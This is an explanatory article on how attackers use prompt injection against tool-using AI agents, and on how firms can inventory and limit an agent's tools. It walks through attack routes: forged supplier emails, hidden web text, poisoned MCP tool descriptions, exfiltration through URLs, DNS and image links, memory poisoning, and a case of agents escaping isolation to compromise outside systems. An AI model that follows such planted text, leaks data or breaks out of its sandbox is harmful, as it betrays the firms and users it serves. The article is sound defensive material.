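# How attackers exploit the tools and permissions of AI systems, and how to defend the boundary

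## What a tool-using AI system is and how it can be misled

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can cause actions. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, reads a file, runs a command or makes a payment. Whoever deploys an agent intends it to take only certain actions. Attackers try to make it take others, mostly by getting their own text into the model's input. This technique has been called prompt injection since 2022. Nobody has found a complete defense, so much of the work of securing an agent is limiting what a successful injection can do.

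An agent's boundary is the set of actions and data flows its deployer intends to allow, plus the controls that enforce those limits. Following a single request through the system helps show where the boundary can fail.

### One cycle of an agent

The language model at the centre only produces text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own" but outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, which other software carries out. In most agents this software is the harness, which also gives the model its text and returns the results of tool calls. The context is all the text the model has available when it produces its next output.

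Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same steps:

1. The harness assembles the context from the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
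4. The harness appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

Step 4 matters most for security, because that is where outside text usually gets in. And it stays in. Codex sends the whole conversation again at every step, Bolin explains, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. A passage that arrives with the second tool call is therefore still in the context at the ninth, where it can affect an action that has nothing obvious to do with the page it came from. (When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which may or may not carry the passage along.)

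Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web page fetching, on its own servers instead of having the deployer run them. It normally feeds the results to the model before the deployer's application receives anything, so a filter in that application cannot screen the pages first.

### The office assistant

Take an invented example, an office assistant at a small firm. It has tools to read the firm's mail, shared files and web pages, to send mail and to pay invoices. The firm intends it to work within these limits:

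- It takes tasks only from the employee who is using it. Mail, files and web pages supply information for those tasks.
- It sends mail only where the employee's request calls for it, and it sends internal files to outsiders only if the employee says so.
- It pays an invoice only when someone in the accounts department asks, and only into the bank account that the firm has on record for that supplier.

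Suppose an employee in accounts asks an AI system to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier. The model outputs a call to the mail search tool. The harness runs the search and appends the supplier's email, including the invoice, to the context. It then calls the model again, and the model outputs a payment call with an amount and an account number. The harness makes the payment and appends the confirmation, and the model writes a closing message to the employee. Both the amount and the account number came from an email that someone outside the firm wrote.

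So far the firm's limits exist only as sentences in the developer's instructions, and no software checks them. Suppose the email also tells the assistant that the supplier has changed banks and that this payment should go to a new account. The model's next output then determines whether the firm loses its money.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A program behind a web form might look up a supplier's invoices by pasting the name a visitor types into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a name with the right punctuation can end the name early and add a command, which the database then runs. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with an empty slot for the name and supplies the name separately. The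 database interprets the command without using the name, so it treats a hostile name as text to search for and finds no matching supplier.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security engineers not to expect a fix for language models like the parameterised query, which enforces a database engine's distinction between commands and values. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from the earlier ones, whoever wrote them. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

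*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the comparison that David C calls dangerous. It treats prompt injection as the latest in a line of attacks, from buffer overflows through SQL injection, that exploit a channel carrying both commands and data. Like David C, however, it holds that the SQL remedy does not transfer. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, but natural language has none, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Both sources put the dependable controls outside the model.

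Better labelling would not completely solve the problem, because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it comes across. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, makes this point. An employee might tell the office assistant to do whatever a colleague asks for in her last email, and an invoice is itself a request to pay. Whether an agent should follow an instruction it finds depends on what the user wanted, whereas in SQL a supplied value is never a command.

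Developers label the messages in a model's context. Every message in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. The results of tool calls have their own marker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

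Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, give the most concrete explanation of why role labels don't reliably tell a model where text came from. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then applied it to text whose style and label disagreed. In one model, style largely overrode the label. When text in the style of a user's message was placed inside a tool-output label, the classifier scored it as 87.6% user text and 9.3% tool output.

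The measure also predicts whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% for the injections that scored as least confusing to 70% for those that scored as most confusing. This correlation could have other explanations, but when Ye and colleagues reworded a different kind of attack to remove its characteristic style and keep its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style is a cause. It is harder to check how far this applies to commercial models, since outsiders usually cannot read their activations.

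Developers could try to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. In a standard model, a word has the same initial numerical representation, or embedding, whether it appears in a command or in a stranger's email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this by applying a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token. They tested this by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case but not in the second. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than with the standard design, on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is carried out) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injection tests, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

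That is a real improvement, but it does not amount to a boundary, because at a 4.9% attack success rate, someone who can send the office assistant a hundred differently worded emails will probably get one through. The method also requires knowing in advance which tokens are data, which is easy if all mail counts as data but hard if an employee has just asked the assistant to follow the instructions in a colleague's email.

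*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and do not enforce a separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it does not establish how much effort an attack takes, and it does not cover every possible design. ASIDE partly addresses the problem by marking each token's role from the start, but it still sends all tokens through the same attention layers, which the preprint identifies as a route by which untrusted text reaches the computation that governs behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures, more practically, that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Anyone securing an agent today would be safer planning as if this conjecture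 were true.

### Direct injection, indirect injection, and two things that resemble them

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect if the system retrieves it from a web page, a document or the output of a tool. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, makes the same distinction. In David C's example of indirect injection, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides text in his CV that tells the system to approve him for interview. The candidate has no access to the system, but it later processes the text he wrote.

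Simon Willison, a programmer, named the attack in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In early discussions, the attacker was generally the user. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built. They also suggested that an attack could make a personal assistant follow instructions in one email and send out private data in another. By 2026, attackers and researchers had compromised many commercial agents by such means.

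Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the terms. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his distinction. Jailbreaking tries to defeat a model's built-in safety filters, typically to give the user output the developer forbids. Prompt injection targets an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, and Willison's definition requires that joining. An employee who coaxes the office assistant into writing instructions for a weapon has jailbroken it. If the same employee, who has no right to make payments, types something that gets an invoice paid, that is direct injection, and the firm is the victim.

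Usage of these terms varies, however. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two standard catalogues of security threats, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A buyer told that a product stops "prompt injection" should ask which attacks the vendor means. The techniques also overlap in practice, since an attacker may need a jailbreak to make the system follow planted instructions it would normally refuse.

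Agents also go wrong without an attacker. The office assistant might pay the same invoice twice, or confuse two suppliers with similar names. Frontier Model Forum distinguishes such accidents from attacks but notes that many of the same controls help with both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for limits that hold whatever causes the forbidden action. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, and no outsider had tricked them.

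The distinction between ordinary mistakes and attacks still matters for testing. A firm can estimate how often ordinary mistakes happen by watching normal work. That rate doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, because an attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and then sends it again.

### The confused deputy

The forged change of bank details exploits a weakness named in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to that directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't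 have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none would work. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to give those. It could refuse names in the system directory, but some people had legitimate access there. It could check names against a list of sensitive files, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler for every new one. The code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to specify which authority a given write should use. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability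 for the output file, which the user can do only if they already hold that capability.

The office assistant is a deputy of this kind. It has the firm's permission to read files, send mail and pay invoices. A stranger has none of these permissions, but the stranger's text enters the same context the assistant uses to make payment calls. The payment system checks whether the assistant is allowed to pay, so a call prompted by the stranger's text passes the check. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, stresses that authorised actions can combine to cause harm. Opening a confidential file and sending an email are both routine, but together, with a stranger's text in the context, they are enough for data theft.

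Assigning the right authority is harder in an agent than in Hardy's compiler. The compiler used separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could in principle give each the right authority. An agent's model processes the employee's request and the stranger's email in a single computation, and nothing on the resulting tool call shows which of them prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the office assistant loses its payment tool as soon as it opens a stranger's email. This prevents the fraud, but it also prevents the assistant from paying any invoice that arrives by email, which is a large part of its purpose. Much of the design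 work on agents tries to reduce this loss of function.

### Who the attacker may be

The most common attacker to plan for is an outsider who can send the firm an email, publish a page that the assistant may fetch, or get a document into a shared folder. This attacker controls little beyond the text they write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that attackers have no access to the model's internals and have not already broken in, and its examples show that they need neither. The outsider cannot see the rest of the context, and often cannot tell whether an attempt worked unless the assistant sends something back, but can easily try again by sending another email.

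A user with few rights is in a stronger position in some ways. For example, a temporary worker at the firm may be allowed to use the assistant to search mail but not to pay anyone. The temp can type to the model directly and adjust each message based on the last reply. If the assistant makes payments with the firm's credentials no matter who is typing, only the model's adherence to its written instructions stops the temp from paying someone through it. The temp can also leave text in shared files for the assistant to find while a colleague from accounts is using it.

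Tool suppliers can also mislead an AI system. Many deployers connect tools from other companies, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside services. The supplier writes the tool's description, which enters the context before the user types anything, and controls the results the tool returns. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that extracts data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. Because the supplier's code also runs, Frontier Model Forum counts a compromised tool as both malicious software and a source of injections. An honest supplier's tool can also be compromised if the supplier is hacked.

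The harness may offer less protection here than a deployer expects. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits. Those servers can also change the list of tools they offer during a conversation, so a tool's description may change after the firm reviews it at installation.

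## Listing what the system reads, what it can reach and what it can change

A firm can protect only the parts of an agent that it knows about, so securing an agent starts with an inventory. The Frontier Model Forum says a tool's risk depends on the data it can read, the state it can change and whether it can send anything outside. ("State" means anything that persists after the action, such as a file, a database record or a bank balance.) An inventory records these three things for every tool, along with the text the tool brings in and the authority it uses.

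### The inventory

1. List every source of text that can reach the model's context and, for each one, who can write to it.
2. List every store of private data that the agent can read.
3. List every outbound channel, meaning any tool or side effect through which data can leave the system.
4. List every tool that changes something, and whether anyone can undo the change.
5. For each tool, record the credential it uses and everything that credential permits.

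For the office assistant, the result might look like this:

| Tool | Untrusted text it brings in | Private data it reads | How data can leave | What it changes | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Mail from anyone | Mailbox | | | Employee's mail account |
| Read shared files | Files from outsiders | Drive | | | Service account for the whole drive |
| Fetch web pages | Any web page | | The address it requests | | None |
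| Send mail | | | The message | Sends messages in the firm's name | Employee's mail account |
| Pay invoices | | | | The firm's bank balance | Firm's bank login |

Credentials usually get too little attention. In this example, the file tool uses a service account that can open every folder, including payroll, which most employees cannot open. Anyone who can steer the assistant can therefore reach payroll, and the firm would not learn this from the description "reads shared files".

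Private stores can also contain credentials for other systems. *Trivial Trojans* (2025), which shows how a malicious weather tool can steal banking data, lists password reset emails among what an attacker could steal through a mail tool. The mailbox entry in the table may therefore represent every account whose reset links go to that mailbox.

Tool descriptions are a poor basis for filling in the table. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers and sorted them by whether they fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. Based on their descriptions, 5,666 tools looked risky. The researchers then ran tools inside a real AI application, planting made-up secrets and marked text where they could, and confirmed 1,062. Some of the rest were presumably harmless, but about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were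 hard to get and others would not run reliably, so an unconfirmed tool isn't necessarily safe. A firm with five tools can test them more thoroughly by putting a fake secret on the drive, asking the assistant to use each tool on it, and watching where the secret turns up.

### Counting the leak paths

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows it can send the private data to the attacker.

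The office assistant has three untrusted sources (mail, web pages and files from outsiders), two private stores (the mailbox and the drive) and two outbound channels (sending mail and fetching web addresses). An instruction in any source could make the assistant take data from either store and send it through either channel, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible leak paths. In one, a stranger's email makes the assistant search the mailbox and mail the results to the stranger. In another, a web page makes it open a file on the drive and then request a web address with the file's contents attached.

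Because the numbers multiply, reducing any one of them to zero removes every leak path. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three properties at once. If the firm removes only the tool for sending mail, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 paths remain. If it removes only web fetching, 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 remain, because that tool both brings in outside text and can send data out.

The count is useful for checking whether the defences cover every route. For example, a firm that inspects all outgoing mail may believe it has covered every leak path when it has covered only six of twelve. The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

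One product can supply the whole combination. Willison's example is the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The server could read issues that anyone can file on a public project, open private projects, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private data out. He also lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found the same kind of flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route that let data out. But a vendor can't do this when the user has combined tools from several suppliers.

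### Tools that look harmless one at a time

A firm that approves tools individually may never notice that together they complete the trifecta of fetching outside text, reading private data and sending data out. In the census by Zhao and colleagues, only two tools and two servers had all three abilities, but 27.2% of servers had at least one tool with one of them, and an agent can use tools from several servers in the same task. *Trivial Trojans* points out that a weather server can instruct the model to query a banking server that the weather server cannot query itself.

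Zhao and colleagues tested this by building ten chains of three tools each, mostly from popular servers, and planting an instruction in the content that each chain would fetch. Nine of the chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts. A chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent mail leaked data in eight of ten attempts. Another used only the mail tools of a Microsoft 365 server, much like the office assistant's, and an incoming email made it send out old emails in three of ten attempts. The one chain that never leaked ended in a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The team says this is because such unrelated tools are hard to link in a plausible instruction.

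When the team tried the web-page-to-mail chain on other models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of them. The tests used three fixed wordings of the attack, so they don't show how the resistant models would do against an attacker who kept rewording it.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous pairs of "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that users add to coding agents. They defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills from one public registry, 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs, and an automated scan flagged 22.25% of them.

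Only about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks, based on a human reviewer's check of a sample of 200, weighted to match the full set. The team still estimates that the registry contains some 14,000 such risks, all of which a scan that checks each skill on its own would miss.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a model the same harmful request with different skills installed. It complied most often with no skills installed. The installed skills determine what an agent can do, but whether it does so depends largely on the model and the request. An inventory covers only what the agent can do, which is safer to plan around because the firm may switch models.

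Software can do some of this checking before deployment. *AgentCap* (2026) describes an analyser that checks every pair of permissions in an agent's configuration. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, it classified all 28 pairs, marked six as prohibited and found no way for the agent to have access to both sensitive data and external communication at once. It also found that the agent could never use its permission to delete a customer, because two of the rules governing that permission conflicted. The office assistant's five tools form ten pairs, four of which connect a private store to an outbound channel. Instructions from three untrusted sources can reach each of those four pairs, which gives the same 12 paths.

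### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. An email could get the office assistant to pay a forged invoice without involving any private data, so none of the 12 paths includes this attack. Willison acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and credits Meta with closing it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties "within a session", until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

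- [A] It can "process untrustworthy inputs".
- [B] It can "have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- [C] It can "change state or communicate externally".

A new session means a fresh context window. Meta says that if a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously and needs supervision, such as human approval.

Meta has widened two of Willison's properties, and both changes are needed to cover the payment example. Paying an invoice changes state, so the assistant has property C even if it can't send messages. The firm's bank account is a sensitive system, so the assistant has property B even if it can't read private files. The payment tool therefore adds three paths to the inventory, one from each untrusted source to an unwanted payment, for a total of 15 including the leak paths.

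The wider wording also covers attacks in which the attacker doesn't need to receive any data. In Meta's example, an attacker uses an email assistant to send phishing messages to the user's friends. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security website, warns that a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors mail to download malware. An attacker might also have an agent delete files or alter records.

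Meta borrowed the name and form of its rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, Chrome's security team will generally not approve a feature that combines untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and an unsafe programming language (one in which an ordinary bug can give an attacker control of the program's memory). A browser developer can often comply by writing the feature in a safer language, which the user will never notice. An agent developer has no equally easy option, because the user may want each of the three properties in Meta's rule.

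### What inventories miss

Firms tend to overlook tools that seem only to read but can also send data out. The clearest example is a tool that fetches web pages, because it sends each page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain almost any text. If an attacker's instruction makes the model append a customer list to the address, the attacker can then read the list in the server's log. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack of this type on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page made to look like a technical guide. The model collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by having a browser visit a malicious site.

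*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds some less obvious channels. One is the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical address of a website. A lookup for a name in the attacker's domain normally reaches a server the attacker runs, so data hidden in the name can get out even if the firm blocks the attacker's website. Another is the log file, where an agent may record sensitive data that an attacker reads later.

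Images can leak data without any tool call. Many chat windows load a picture when the model's answer contains a link to one. An injected instruction can make the model write a link with private data in the address, and the employee's computer then sends that data to the attacker when it displays the answer. Since the chat window makes the request, a list of the agent's tools will not show this channel. If the office assistant's window loads images this way, the assistant has three outbound channels instead of two, and the number of leak paths rises from 12 to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18.

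Firms easily mistake the text in an assistant's memory for their own. Some assistants save notes from one session and load them in the next. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls a poisoned memory entry a backdoor that loads in every session. Adding memory to the office assistant gives it a fourth untrusted source, which raises the number of leak paths to 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 and the number of paths to an unwanted payment from three to four.

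Memory also undermines the Rule of Two, because the rule counts properties within a single session. Say an assistant reads web pages on Monday, with no access to private data, and saves a note about a supplier. On Tuesday, in a new session, it uses the mailbox and the payment system but reads nothing from outside. Each session appears to have only two of Meta's properties. But if the text of Monday's note came from an attacker's web page, that text is in the assistant's context on Tuesday, when it can make payments. A firm can avoid this mistake by treating memory as untrusted if it was saved in a session that had read anything untrusted.

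Shared files cause a similar problem, because people tend to classify a file by where it is stored or who created it. An employee may have created the delivery schedule on the firm's drive, but if the paper supplier has permission to edit it, the supplier can write to the assistant's context. So can anyone who fills in a public web form whose answers are collected in a spreadsheet the assistant reads. The inventory should classify each file by who can change its content now, and someone has to update the inventory when sharing settings change.

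### Where the rules forbid too much, and where they allow harm

The office assistant breaks both rules, and so would most assistants that people want to buy. McKerchar calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that pilot projects fail when firms restrict an agent too heavily. Meta offers three ways to bring its email assistant within the rule, which can also be applied to the office assistant. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, it loses property A, but it also never sees an invoice from a new supplier. If it has no access to sensitive systems or data, it loses property B, but it also loses the mailbox and the bank account and can do little. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, this limits property C. This third option keeps most of the assistant's value, provided the firm puts similar limits on payments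 and web requests.

As the last version shows, complying with the rule often means restricting a property without removing it. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant reads the web, knows the user's private details, makes reservations and pays deposits. Meta counts it as lacking property C because a person confirms each action and the agent can visit only addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. Whether such a system really has two properties or three depends on how well those restrictions work.

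Meta also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. It might browse the internet with no access to internal systems, then gain that access and permanently lose the ability to communicate. This prevents leaks, but it would not be enough for the office assistant, because text from the web would still be in the context when the payment tool became available. Under Meta's definition of property C, the switch would have to disable payments as well.

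A system that complies with the rule can still do damage. For example, if an agent reads web pages and sends mail but has no access to private data, an attacker could still use it to send fraudulent messages from the firm's address. One could fairly read Meta's wording as counting the firm's mail account as a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. The rule's protection therefore depends on how well the firm judges what counts as sensitive.

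Untrusted input is hard to remove. An assistant that reads only colleagues' mail will still read a stranger's text when a colleague forwards it. Keeping outside text away also does not prevent ordinary mistakes. Meta says that the rule does not cover such mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements rather than replaces least privilege (giving each component only the permissions its task needs).

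An agent that reads strangers' email and private files can still cause a loss even if it can only answer the employee using it and can't send anything or make payments. Suppose a forged email announces that the paper supplier has changed banks, and the employee asks the assistant for the supplier's account number. The assistant gives the number from the forged email, and the employee makes the payment by hand. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as one of the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, but here the firm loses as much money as if the assistant had made the payment itself.

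## How an attacker's text reaches the system

An attacker choosing among the text sources in the inventory will care about what they must control to write there, when the agent will read the text, and how long it stays available. Chu treats duration as a separate dimension, distinguishing attacks that occur within one model call from those that last a session and those that carry over into later sessions.

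Text that enters the context normally stays there for the rest of the session, so the last column below shows how long each source can keep delivering it to new sessions.

| Route | What the attacker must control | When the agent reads the text | How long the source can deliver it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | An account on the system, or a link the user clicks | At once | That session only |
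| Web page | The page, or a comment or listing on it | When it fetches the page | Until the site removes it |
| Email | Any mail account | When it searches or summarises the mailbox | Until someone deletes the message |
| Calendar entry | An address that can send invitations | When it checks that date | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Shared document | Permission to edit, or a file an employee saves | When a search returns the file | Until someone edits the text out |
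| Code repository | A public issue, or a change the project accepts | When it works on the project | Until a maintainer removes it |
| Tool result | The tool, or the data behind it | At each call | As long as the tool or data stays compromised |
| Tool description | The tool | Before the user's request | As long as the tool stays connected |
| Memory | Any other route, if the agent saves the text | In later sessions | Until someone deletes the entry |
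| Another agent | Anything that agent reads | When it hands over its work | That session only |

### Text that arrives as the user's own

A dishonest user can type an injection, and an outsider can also put one into an honest user's input. Many AI assistants accept links that open a chat with the prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and in emails. In the prompt, the company asked for the summary the reader wanted, then told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant reads the prompt as soon as the reader clicks the button.

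These links combine features of direct and indirect injection, because a stranger wrote the text but it enters the context labelled as the user's. If the office assistant accepts such links, a forged supplier email could carry a button marked "Check this invoice" whose prompt also contains an instruction to make a payment. A defence that treats only retrieved text as untrusted would let that prompt through.

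Browser assistants have a related weakness. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click in six lines of code and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, this happened silently. The attacker needs an extension on the victim's computer, which is much harder to get than a click on a link, and can start only those nine tasks.

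### Web pages

An attacker can plant text on a website without owning it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and traced 80.6% of the injections they found to the sites' own operators. Another 17.6% were in content that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. A firm that limits its assistant to reputable sites therefore still exposes it to text from strangers.

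People looking at these pages would rarely notice anything. About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code or HTTP headers (information that a server sends with a page). When the researchers loaded the pages, they could see only 236 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements. Most of the others were still there but hidden, often because the text was the same colour as the background or another element covered it. About a third had disappeared since the original crawl.

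Whether a hidden passage reaches the model depends on how the harness converts the page. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, and gave each model every page in four formats. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, and in 1.1% with either the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page. The rate was 0.2% when they received the server's full response, including headers.

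The team thinks models resisted more injections in the formats that include code because the code shows when a passage is in a comment or a hidden element, and plain text removes that clue. But some of the apparent resistance came from trials that didn't finish. The longer formats overflowed some models' context and caused errors in 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the full-response trials. The attack success rate for plain text may also be too low, because stripping a page to its text removes the headers, so an injection in a header would never have reached the model.

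Checking a page once in advance doesn't establish that it is safe. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a page that decoded its hidden instructions inside the browser after a delay, so a scanner that checked too early would miss them. A site can also send one version of a page to AI agents and another to everyone else. Planted text can last a long time. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the affected pages, 65.8% of those available from a year earlier already contained an injection.

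### Mail, calendars, files and code

Email is the easiest way into the office assistant, since anyone can send it. HTML mail uses the same markup as web pages, so the same methods of hiding text work. Gibney reports a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email took control of a summariser (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). The system had no defences, so the test shows that the route works but not how well a defended product would resist.

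An injection may take effect without any direct input from the user, according to Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. An assistant that summarises messages as they arrive, or prepares a briefing every morning, would read a stranger's email before anyone at the firm had opened it. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with a single email.

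A calendar invitation gives the attacker more control over timing. Its description can hold as much text as a short email, and an assistant will probably read it when the employee asks about the day of the event. An attacker who knows the firm pays its suppliers on the last Friday of the month could schedule the event for that morning. Some calendars add invitations automatically, without the employee accepting them.

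An attacker who plants text in a shared document has to predict what people will search for. A file called "Supplier bank details" is likely to turn up when someone asks the assistant to pay a supplier. To get the file into a shared folder, the attacker needs either permission to edit the folder or an employee who saves an email attachment there. The employee's copy is more dangerous in one respect, because it appears to come from a colleague.

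The firm's programmers may also use coding agents, which read source files, comments, error messages and bug reports. Many load a file of project instructions at the start of a session. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, but changing the instruction file usually requires a maintainer's approval. If an attacker's change is accepted, it will reach every programmer who downloads the project, and their agents may treat it as guidance from the project's owners.

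### Poisoned tools and tool descriptions

A legitimate tool, such as the office assistant's mail tool, can deliver an attacker's text when it returns a message from a stranger. In this case, the attacker controls only the message, not the tool, and has to wait for a call that fetches it.

An attacker who controls a tool can also write its description, which can affect the model even if the agent never calls the tool. Suppose the firm adds a currency converter. The attacker could write in its description that every payment requires a "verification" message to an outside address. An employee who asks to pay the paper supplier would have no reason to suspect the converter and would probably never see its description.

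A compromised tool's code can do anything its own permissions allow. A converter installed on an employee's computer might read the files there, whereas one on the supplier's server could not. The tool's text, however, can affect how the model uses every other tool. Even if a converter had no access to the firm's network, its description could make the assistant open the shared drive and include a file's contents in the next conversion request. Isolating the tool's code would not prevent this, because the assistant itself would be sending the file.

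In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a backdoor in postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark had not published the server. Early versions worked as described, but an update added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an outside address. Because the attack was entirely in the code, the attacker didn't have to mislead a model, and a filter looking for suspicious instructions would have found none.

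A review at installation would not have helped anyone who installed an early version, because that version was harmless and the backdoor arrived later in a routine update. A firm therefore needs to review the exact version it runs and repeat the review whenever the tool's code or description changes.

### How a web page becomes a memory

In a 2026 demonstration for Forcepoint, Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, sets out how an attacker could poison the memory of a company travel assistant that can browse the web:

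1. The attacker publishes a page intended to rank highly in searches for emergency travel advice. It contains an ordinary weather warning, plus hidden text that names a fake company, ABC Travel Support, as the official provider for emergency bookings.
2. The assistant finds the page while working on a travel question, and its browser tool downloads it.
3. A separate program removes the markup and passes all the text to the model. The model can no longer tell which sentences were hidden.
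4. The assistant saves the claim about ABC Travel Support in its long-term memory as a useful fact.
5. A month later, the employee says that a flight has been cancelled and asks what to do. The assistant retrieves the saved fact and recommends the attacker's company.

After step 4, the claim looks like part of the assistant's existing knowledge, and a log of the second session would contain only an ordinary question, a stored fact and a helpful answer.

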